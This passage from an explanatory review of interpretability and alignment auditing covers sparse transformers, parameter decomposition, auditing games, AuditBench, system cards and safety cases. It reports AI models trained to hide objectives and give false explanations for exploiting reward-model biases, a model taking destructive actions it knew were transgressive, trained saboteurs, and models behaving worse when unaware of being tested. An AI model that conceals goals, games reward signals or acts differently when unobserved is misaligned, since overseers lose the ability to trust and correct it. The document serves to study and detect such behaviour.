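Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid these problems by training models that are easier to take apart. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes their small language models for Python code, in which nearly every weight is zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then exchange information with only a few others, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

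The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The program held every other part of the model at its average value, so those parts carried no information about the input. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model equally good at predicting code. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply.

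The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections in total, so a researcher could plausibly have found the circuit by following them, without choosing the task first.

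Another circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one square bracket or two. A list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The circuit gives each opening bracket a value and averages these values over all the preceding text. If the average is high enough, the circuit closes both lists.

This explanation predicts that the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.1 after 20, the same as one opening bracket after 10. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. They also made the model close too many brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

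Both predictions are about inputs outside the task the researchers used to derive the circuit. An assessor who tested the model only on short lists would have missed its failure on long ones.

The description of the bracket circuit, with seven nodes and four connections, is still simplified because it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that also take part. The researchers chose this circuit and two others for detailed study because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. For more complex tasks, some concepts were spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

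The larger drawback is reduced capability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting code. Making it larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both its predictions and its interpretability, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

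Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activity into an existing ordinary model's and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to use the other type. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They suggest using this approach on a narrow subject such as deception to provide evidence for a safety case, but have not yet tried it.

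*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can individually interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models, which is not true of ordinary models.

### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition divides the weights of a model that developers have already trained. In April 2026, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and their collaborators applied it to a complete, though small, language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each table of weights *W* as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder Δ:

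*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

For incoming activity *x*, piece *c* contributes *u*c(*v*c · *x*). It responds to one direction in *x*, *v*c, and adds to one direction in the output, *u*c. If *x* is at right angles to *v*c, the piece contributes nothing and can be removed for that token without changing the result.

A separate network estimates how necessary each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then adjusts the pieces and the estimates to reduce five kinds of loss, which penalise

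- changes in the model's output when the unnecessary pieces are set to random strengths
- changes in the output when a search sets those pieces to the most damaging strengths it can find
- the number of pieces that each token needs
- pieces that many different tokens need, which encourages each piece to have a single job
- the size of the remainder.

The tests with random and damaging strengths are stricter than removing all the unnecessary pieces at once. Suppose one piece raises a score by 10 and another lowers it by 10. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would seem unnecessary under the simpler test. The stricter tests can also remove one without the other, which changes the score by 10 and shows that both are necessary. Researchers need to know about both to explain how the model works.

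The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The researchers divided all of these parameters into pieces except the ones that convert between tokens and numbers. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, and training used about 10,000 of them. On average, 205 pieces are necessary for a given token.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested how much the pieces explain by running the model on them and measuring how well it predicted text. The last column below shows how far through its training the original model was when it predicted text equally well.

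| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unnecessary pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces rated above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces rated above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the pieces rated above 0, the model is no better than the original was after about an eighth of its training. Much of what the original learned later therefore depends on pieces that the method treats as unnecessary. The differences in loss look small by comparison. A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7% for the correct next token, and a loss of 2.94 to 5.3%.

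The search for damaging strengths shows the same weakness. After 20 steps, the output had changed moderately, by 0.83 on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. After 160 steps, the change was 25, and the model's predictions no longer resembled the original's. The supposedly unnecessary pieces can therefore still have large effects in combination. This does not mean that the model is unsafe, because users cannot alter the weights in this way. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that the decomposition is not robust to a long search, but they argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

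The method seems to avoid feature splitting. When the number of available pieces was varied from half to four times the original, training always used between 6,500 and 7,000 by this test's measure, whereas transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 features used nearly all of them. The strict tests explain the difference. If the method split one mechanism into many narrow copies and rated only one as necessary for each token, the tests would switch on several others too and make the output far too large.

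The comparison with transcoders is closer in other respects. The weight pieces gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of parts when the researchers trained each method in its usual way, but had no clear advantage when the methods had matching objectives. The researchers also asked a language model to find the one text that did not belong among texts selected by the same piece or feature. After they excluded pieces with very low ratings, the remaining pieces did about as well on this test as features from transcoders trained in the usual way.

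Weight pieces can also explain attention, which the original attribution graphs take as given. How strongly one position attends to another depends on a sum of contributions from pairs of pieces, with one piece for each position. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair that makes the model attend to recent words. Both pieces are spread over several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would have shown only part of the mechanism. When the team removed pieces of the relevant type one by one, attention to recent words fell greatly only if the removed piece belonged to this pair. According to Gao and colleagues, mechanisms spread over several heads are also the reason the method of Kamath and colleagues does not usually produce simple attention circuits.

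Some pieces still seem to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether *v*c · *x* is positive or negative. The researchers nevertheless understood the pieces well enough to edit the model's weights by hand and predictably change how it predicts emotions. They call this a proof of concept. It tests an explanation of one behaviour in a four-layer model, and an assessor would need to repeat such tests on a much larger model before relying on the method there.

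## Inspecting a language model's internals before release

Bushnaq and colleagues knew which behaviour they wanted to change before they edited their small model. A company about to release a large model has the harder task of checking it for harmful tendencies that nobody has described yet. Auditors of a real model rarely learn whether they missed something, so researchers practise on models with known flaws. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a particular flaw and conceal it, and another group tries to identify the flaw.

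### A model trained to please its graders

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic held such a game in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The flaw concerned reward models, which are networks that score a chat model's answers during training. Developers want the scores to match people's preferences, but reward models often have biases that a chat model can learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases. One was that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate. The chat model first learned about the biases from made-up documents. Further training taught it to exploit them and then to hide that it was doing so.

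Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available language model. They trained the model on text about five of the biases without ever rewarding it for exploiting them, and the finished model exploited them anyway. This suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather than a list of separate habits.

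The last stage of training made the model secretive. In one conversation, a user asked why it had restated a percentage as odds. Before that stage, the model said that reward models were biased in favour of this. Afterwards, it said that it simply found odds a helpful way to express probabilities. An automated questioner almost never got the model to admit its secret, even when the researchers had told the questioner the secret in advance.

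Four human teams played the original game. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, report that three of them found the hidden objective.

An auditor can try to get past a model's secrecy by having it write in a role in which it wasn't trained to conceal anything. For example, the model can write the user's next message, or continue a text that describes the assistant from outside. In the original model, 1.2% of the generated user messages and 11.4% of the outside descriptions revealed something about the reward-model biases. Even the lower rate is useful, because an auditor who draws 100 user messages has about a 70% chance of getting at least one that is revealing, though they still have to recognise it.

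In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero over 100 samples each. The drop for the outside descriptions is real, because a model with a rate of 11.4% would produce 100 clean samples only about once in 180,000 attempts. The drop for the user messages could be luck, since a model with a rate of 1.2% would produce 100 clean samples 30% of the time.

### What internal evidence added

The researchers who built the replication also searched it with a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the autoencoder's features by how active they were just before the model's answers and examined the top 20. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film, encouraging the user to vote or adding needless decimal places. It was also active on the made-up documents about reward models.

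A shared feature is good evidence that the model connects these behaviours internally, which nobody could tell from the behaviours alone. But in the original Llama model, the feature mostly responds to technical subjects such as chemistry, so its usual label would not have suggested reward models. The researchers also knew the answer when they looked, and recognising a pattern is easier than discovering it, as with the named signals in the 6502. They say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

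People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the model's hidden objective. Anthropic therefore built agents, language models that can use tools over many steps, and had them play the game repeatedly from the same starting point. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on early ideas. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

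Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning the auditing game. In one investigation, an agent used the interpretability tools to hypothesise that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model. The result may not carry over to other audits, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents. The training data also contained documents describing the biases, so an auditor with a good search term could find the explanation there.

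*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a way to get clues without examining the model's internals. It compares the model's scores for possible next tokens before and after the extra training, and lists the tokens that stand out. On the replication, this produced words linked to at least a third of the 52 biases, including "chocolate" and the name of the programming language Kotlin. The results depend on the text used for the comparison. The bias towards colour words in Spanish answers, for example, appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text. An auditor also needs the earlier version of the model, and still has to work out what the listed words have in common.

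### Fifty-six models with secrets

A single game can favour one tool by accident, so the AuditBench collection has 56 models, based on Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model secretly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. AuditBench implants each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour. It then uses two methods to train each version not to confess, which gives four models per behaviour.

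The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended with ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten described the real behaviour.

| Tools available to the agent | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | No | 35.5% |
| Chat and many automatically written texts to continue | No | 58.0% |
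| Chat and many automatically prompted user messages | No | 53.2% |
| Chat and many automatically written openings for answers | No | 51.6% |
| Chat and a report on earlier test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Steering means adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activity while it answers. Adding the honesty direction did harm because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

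Other internal tools sometimes helped. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. But on models with the stronger training against confession, agents with these tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than agents with chat alone. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

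One of the successes concerned a model that expresses scepticism about AI regulation when users bring up specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. When it also had features from a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards AI governance, it succeeded in 8. But with automatically written prompts and no access to the internals, it succeeded in 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence. For example, a model trained to cheat on programming problems had active features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems. The auditing agent saw these features and asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked for cheating. The agent's limitations may therefore explain part of the poor result for internal tools, and a more capable agent might learn more from the same features.

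The success rates also overstate how well all the tools would work in a real audit. An auditor of a real model has no answer key showing which of ten guesses is right. Every AuditBench model also has a hidden behavior, so the rates do not measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

### Whether the tools reveal more than good questions would

If a model will explain its own behaviour to anyone who asks the right question, an interpretability tool may seem useful only because it prompted someone to ask that question. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the tool from the effect of better questions, using 720 small language models. Each model makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to violate a safety policy, from ten pieces of information, following a hidden rule that uses one to four of them.

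For instance, a model might break the policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some learned no explanation, and the rest learned to give a false one, such as that the user was unauthorised and the request was complex. An auditing agent saw ten decisions and then had to predict others.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can help. Let *D* be the decisions the agent has seen, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it. If Acc is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the given information, then

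Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

*I* measures how much information the tool's output adds about the decision once everything else is known. If *I* is only 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits), the tool can raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the rule, *I* is zero and no tool can raise accuracy.

In the experiments, asking models about their decisions worked at least as well as any internal tool when the models explained themselves truthfully. The best tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points when models gave no explanation or a false one. These tools calculate how much a small change in each piece of information would shift the model's decision. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which information was present, such as a mention of logging, and hardly indicated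 whether that information affected the decision.

Zhong and colleagues argue that methods which struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in real audits. Their argument seems right for circuit tracing, which is supposed to show what drives a decision. It is less certain for sparse autoencoders, because a hidden goal such as opposition to regulation may correspond to a recognisable feature, whereas "risk above 70" does not.

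A tool's usefulness can depend on which bias the auditor is looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports an audit of medical models with implanted biases. All three internal tools helped auditors find biases about race, but steering lowered the auditors' score by 0.21 for biases about age. Chatting with a model tended to work better the more often its output stated the bias (correlation 0.79).

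Researchers planted flaws in all these models through narrow extra training, and such flaws may leave clearer traces than tendencies that develop gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether the benefits measured in auditing games carry over to behaviours that arise on their own.

Anthropic has also tested its complete audit procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave five models to a human auditor assisted by an automated agent. Three of the models had been trained to sabotage Anthropic. The auditor identified all three and did not accuse the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, which made the test easier. The sample was also small. A procedure that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three 5% of the time.

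### What system cards report about internals

Developers usually release a model with a system card, which describes the tests they ran and the results. Anthropic's cards include some evidence from the model's internals. One experiment, on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from 2026, addressed the worry that a model behaves well in tests because it recognises them. Anthropic studied this recognition, called evaluation awareness, as part of its alignment assessment, which examines whether the model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

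The researchers inhibited internal patterns that represent awareness of being tested, then repeated their automated behavioural audits. If the model's good behaviour depended on these patterns, inhibiting them should make it behave worse. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes their finding that some kinds of bad behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the company deploying the model. Results on other evaluations changed little.

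The experiment gives limited support to the claim that the tests reflect normal use. It also suggests that the tests may underestimate how often the model helps with misuse in real use. Anthropic offers another interpretation, that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be equally careful with real requests. Mowshowitz thinks this should not be hard to check. One way would be to inhibit the same patterns while the model handles harmful requests that it does not appear to suspect are tests. If the model became more cooperative there too, Anthropic's interpretation would be more plausible.

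Steering may also not have fully suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Mowshowitz reports that it made the model mention tests less often but had less effect on unspoken awareness. If much of that awareness remained, the experiment could understate how differently the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model has learned the rules it breaks. This matters because stating the rules more clearly would do little if the model has already learned them. However, the finding depends on whether researchers labelled the model's internal patterns correctly.

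Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers to a Risk Report from August, before the model's release, for the reasoning. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic calls its automated behavioural audit the most comprehensive alignment test it runs. The audit covers thousands of simulated scenarios, and Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far. These descriptions suggest that Anthropic based its judgement mainly on the model's behaviour and the wider risk argument, and used evidence from the model's internals as support.

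Outside testing did not fill the gap. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days through an ordinary programming interface. It examined whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research, and its summary explicitly excludes the model's alignment.

Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It did so because it had become more uncertain after disclosing incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, outside the alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the card for one of the newer models released since.

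An independent critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, finds some verdicts in an earlier card more confident than the methods warrant. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model does not write down. The critique also argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness, and that the AI evaluators come largely from the same family as the model, so they may share its blind spots. Internal evidence could help with unwritten reasoning and evaluation awareness, since it does not depend on what the model writes.

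### Full understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about what inspecting a model's internals should achieve. Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations in the field. One of these, ambitious interpretability, aims for a complete mechanistic understanding of models. Another, pragmatic interpretability, aims for safety interventions and measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem.

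The case for seeking a complete explanation of a model is strongest when an assessor wants to claim that the model has no hidden objective. A partial explanation cannot establish this, because the objective may be in the part left unexplained. But complete explanations are a long way off, since ARC's researchers have not achieved one even for a network with 432 parameters.

Pragmatists reply that developers will not delay releases, and that a tool is worth using if it helps auditors catch more problems than they would without it. AuditBench and Pando measure this. So far, their results give pragmatists more reason to invest in generating good prompts than in most internal tools. That could change, since Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter their tools' raw output in several stages before an agent could use it. The weakness of the pragmatic approach is that it relies on a proxy, since a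 tool that finds implanted quirks may not find problems that arise on their own.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to the ambitious programme on more general grounds, arguing that complex systems are hard to explain in terms of their parts. The whole-cell model partly supports this, because fast DNA copying made up for a late start only when the submodels ran together. But Karr and colleagues could explain the effect. The example is evidence against studying parts in isolation, but it doesn't settle whether people can explain a whole system after watching it run.

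Assessors can also avoid the objection when their claim is narrow. The experiment on Opus 4.6 needed a pattern that represents awareness of tests and a way to inhibit it, and the researchers could learn something useful without a circuit diagram of the model. No such shortcut is known for showing that a model contains no hidden objective of any kind, so the objection still applies to that claim.

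### Whether understanding models makes them safer

Barez and colleagues' survey from November 2026 centres on whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They say mechanistic understanding can support editing, steering and monitoring, but that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They treat these methods as one approach among many, to be combined with behavioural evaluation, and list when mechanistic understanding is necessary as one of the field's open problems.

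They also warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence, and that safety guarantees built on it may fail unexpectedly. A simple calculation shows how easily an audit can do this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the audit finds such objectives 22% of the time, which was the agents' average on the hardest AuditBench models. Suppose also that the audit never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden objective is

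(0.10 × 0.78) / (0.10 × 0.78 + 0.90) ≈ 8%.

The clean result lowers the estimated risk from 10% to 8%. Someone told only that auditors inspected the model's internals and found nothing may think the risk is much lower than that. To prevent this mistake, developers have to report how often the same audit finds problems known to exist.

### How a safety case fits the evidence together

A safety case makes it easier to see how much a conclusion depends on each piece of evidence. It starts with a top claim, for example that the model will not cause severe harm in a stated use. An argument divides this claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Side claims justify the steps between them, for example by stating why success in a test implies success in real use. Anything that would undermine a claim or step is a defeater, which the developer has to answer or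 record as unresolved.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has some of this structure. Its argument about sabotage consists of numbered claims. The first is about what to expect given earlier models and training incentives, and the second is about the results of the alignment assessment.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a fuller example about scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues its own goals. The main claim was that scheming by the company's model could not cause severe harm inside Google. The company argued that such harm requires stealth and situational awareness, and that the model had too little of both. Its evidence came from tests used as proxies for these abilities.

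Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examine this case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* and list defeaters for it. A model that recognises a test could hide what it can do. Both smaller claims depend on the same kind of test, so one fault could undermine both. On two of five tasks, noisy results from human testers reversed the comparison between the model and people. An experiment like the one on Opus 4.6 could help to answer the first defeater, but it would not address the other two.

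### Four things a decision-maker has to understand

In the past, writing a good safety case was enough to show that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett and colleagues think this is no longer safe to assume, because developers work under growing time pressure and AI systems can generate documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them. In August 2026 they proposed that developers should state and test understanding separately. The person who decides on a release would have to understand four things:

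- the safety justification, which is the claims, argument and evidence
- the system in its context, including its controls and surroundings
- the decision, including what follows if it is wrong
- the choice of this decision over the alternatives.

The last of these affects all the others, since a decision-maker may understand every detail of the answer to the wrong question.

The proposal also requires developers to list the simplifications in their argument. Barrett and colleagues take the term "felicitous falsehood" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin for a deliberately inaccurate description that helps people see something important. Such a description has to be true enough for the decision at hand. The four-parameter model of ERK, for instance, is true enough for a decision about EGF but misleading for one about NGF. In the scheming case, one candidate simplification was the assumption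 that stealth in humans and in AI systems is equivalent. The reviewers had to judge whether each candidate was a felicitous falsehood, a useful assumption or grounds for a defeater.

The decision-maker would then demonstrate five abilities for each of the four things. The right-hand column below shows how these abilities apply to the experiment on Opus 4.6. Barrett and colleagues do not use this example.

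| Ability | What the decision-maker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Traces how the claims follow from the evidence | Says why worse behaviour after the intervention would count against the tests |
| Explain | Retells the argument in their own words | Describes the experiment to a sceptical colleague |
| Predict | Says how the case would respond to a change | Says what would follow if the model could recognise tests in some other way |
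| Challenge | Finds weaknesses | Points out that the intervention may have impaired the recognition of misuse |
| Revise | Says how the case would have to change | Proposes a more limited release if the experiment proves unreliable |

No one person can understand every part of a large case, so a decision-maker may rely on someone else's understanding. They have to say where they do so and why the trust is justified.

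They also keep a list of what they don't fully understand, recording how well they understand each item and whether the decision depends on understanding it. If someone needs only the result of an evaluation, not knowing how it works inside is harmless. If they only partly understand an assumption that the decision depends on, they have to learn enough to understand it, justify relying on someone else or decline to decide.

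### What the trial tested

Barrett and colleagues tried the method for 12 weeks with a team of four, supported by a research leader and the method's developer. The team played experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. The company wanted to use an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, a Google model, and hoped to build on Google DeepMind's safety case.

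The case was a poor fit. It relied on Google's own oversight, which customers do not get with the model. The reviewers estimated its threshold for severe harm at more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. The team widened the system under assessment to include monitoring and the robots' own protections. It also replaced the decision to deploy the agent with a less risky decision to invest in controls and gather evidence for a later deployment decision.

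The exercise therefore changed what the team proposed to do, which is more useful than only improving the document. Writing down what they did not understand also made team members admit gaps in parts of the safety case they had helped build. But one team's work on an imaginary company cannot show that the method leads to better decisions than an ordinary safety case. The new controls had not been implemented, so there was no evidence about them to assess, and the case was too undeveloped to estimate the remaining risk.

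The team also applied the method in outline to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. That argument is much more uncertain and has to rely more on theory and indirect evidence. Barrett and colleagues think the method still applies, and add that knowing people cannot understand a very advanced system may itself be useful to a decision-maker.

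The team devised tests for all five abilities but gave them to nobody, so the trial did not show whether anyone can measure a decision-maker's understanding. Barrett and colleagues also leave open how far trust can extend in a large organisation, where a chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.
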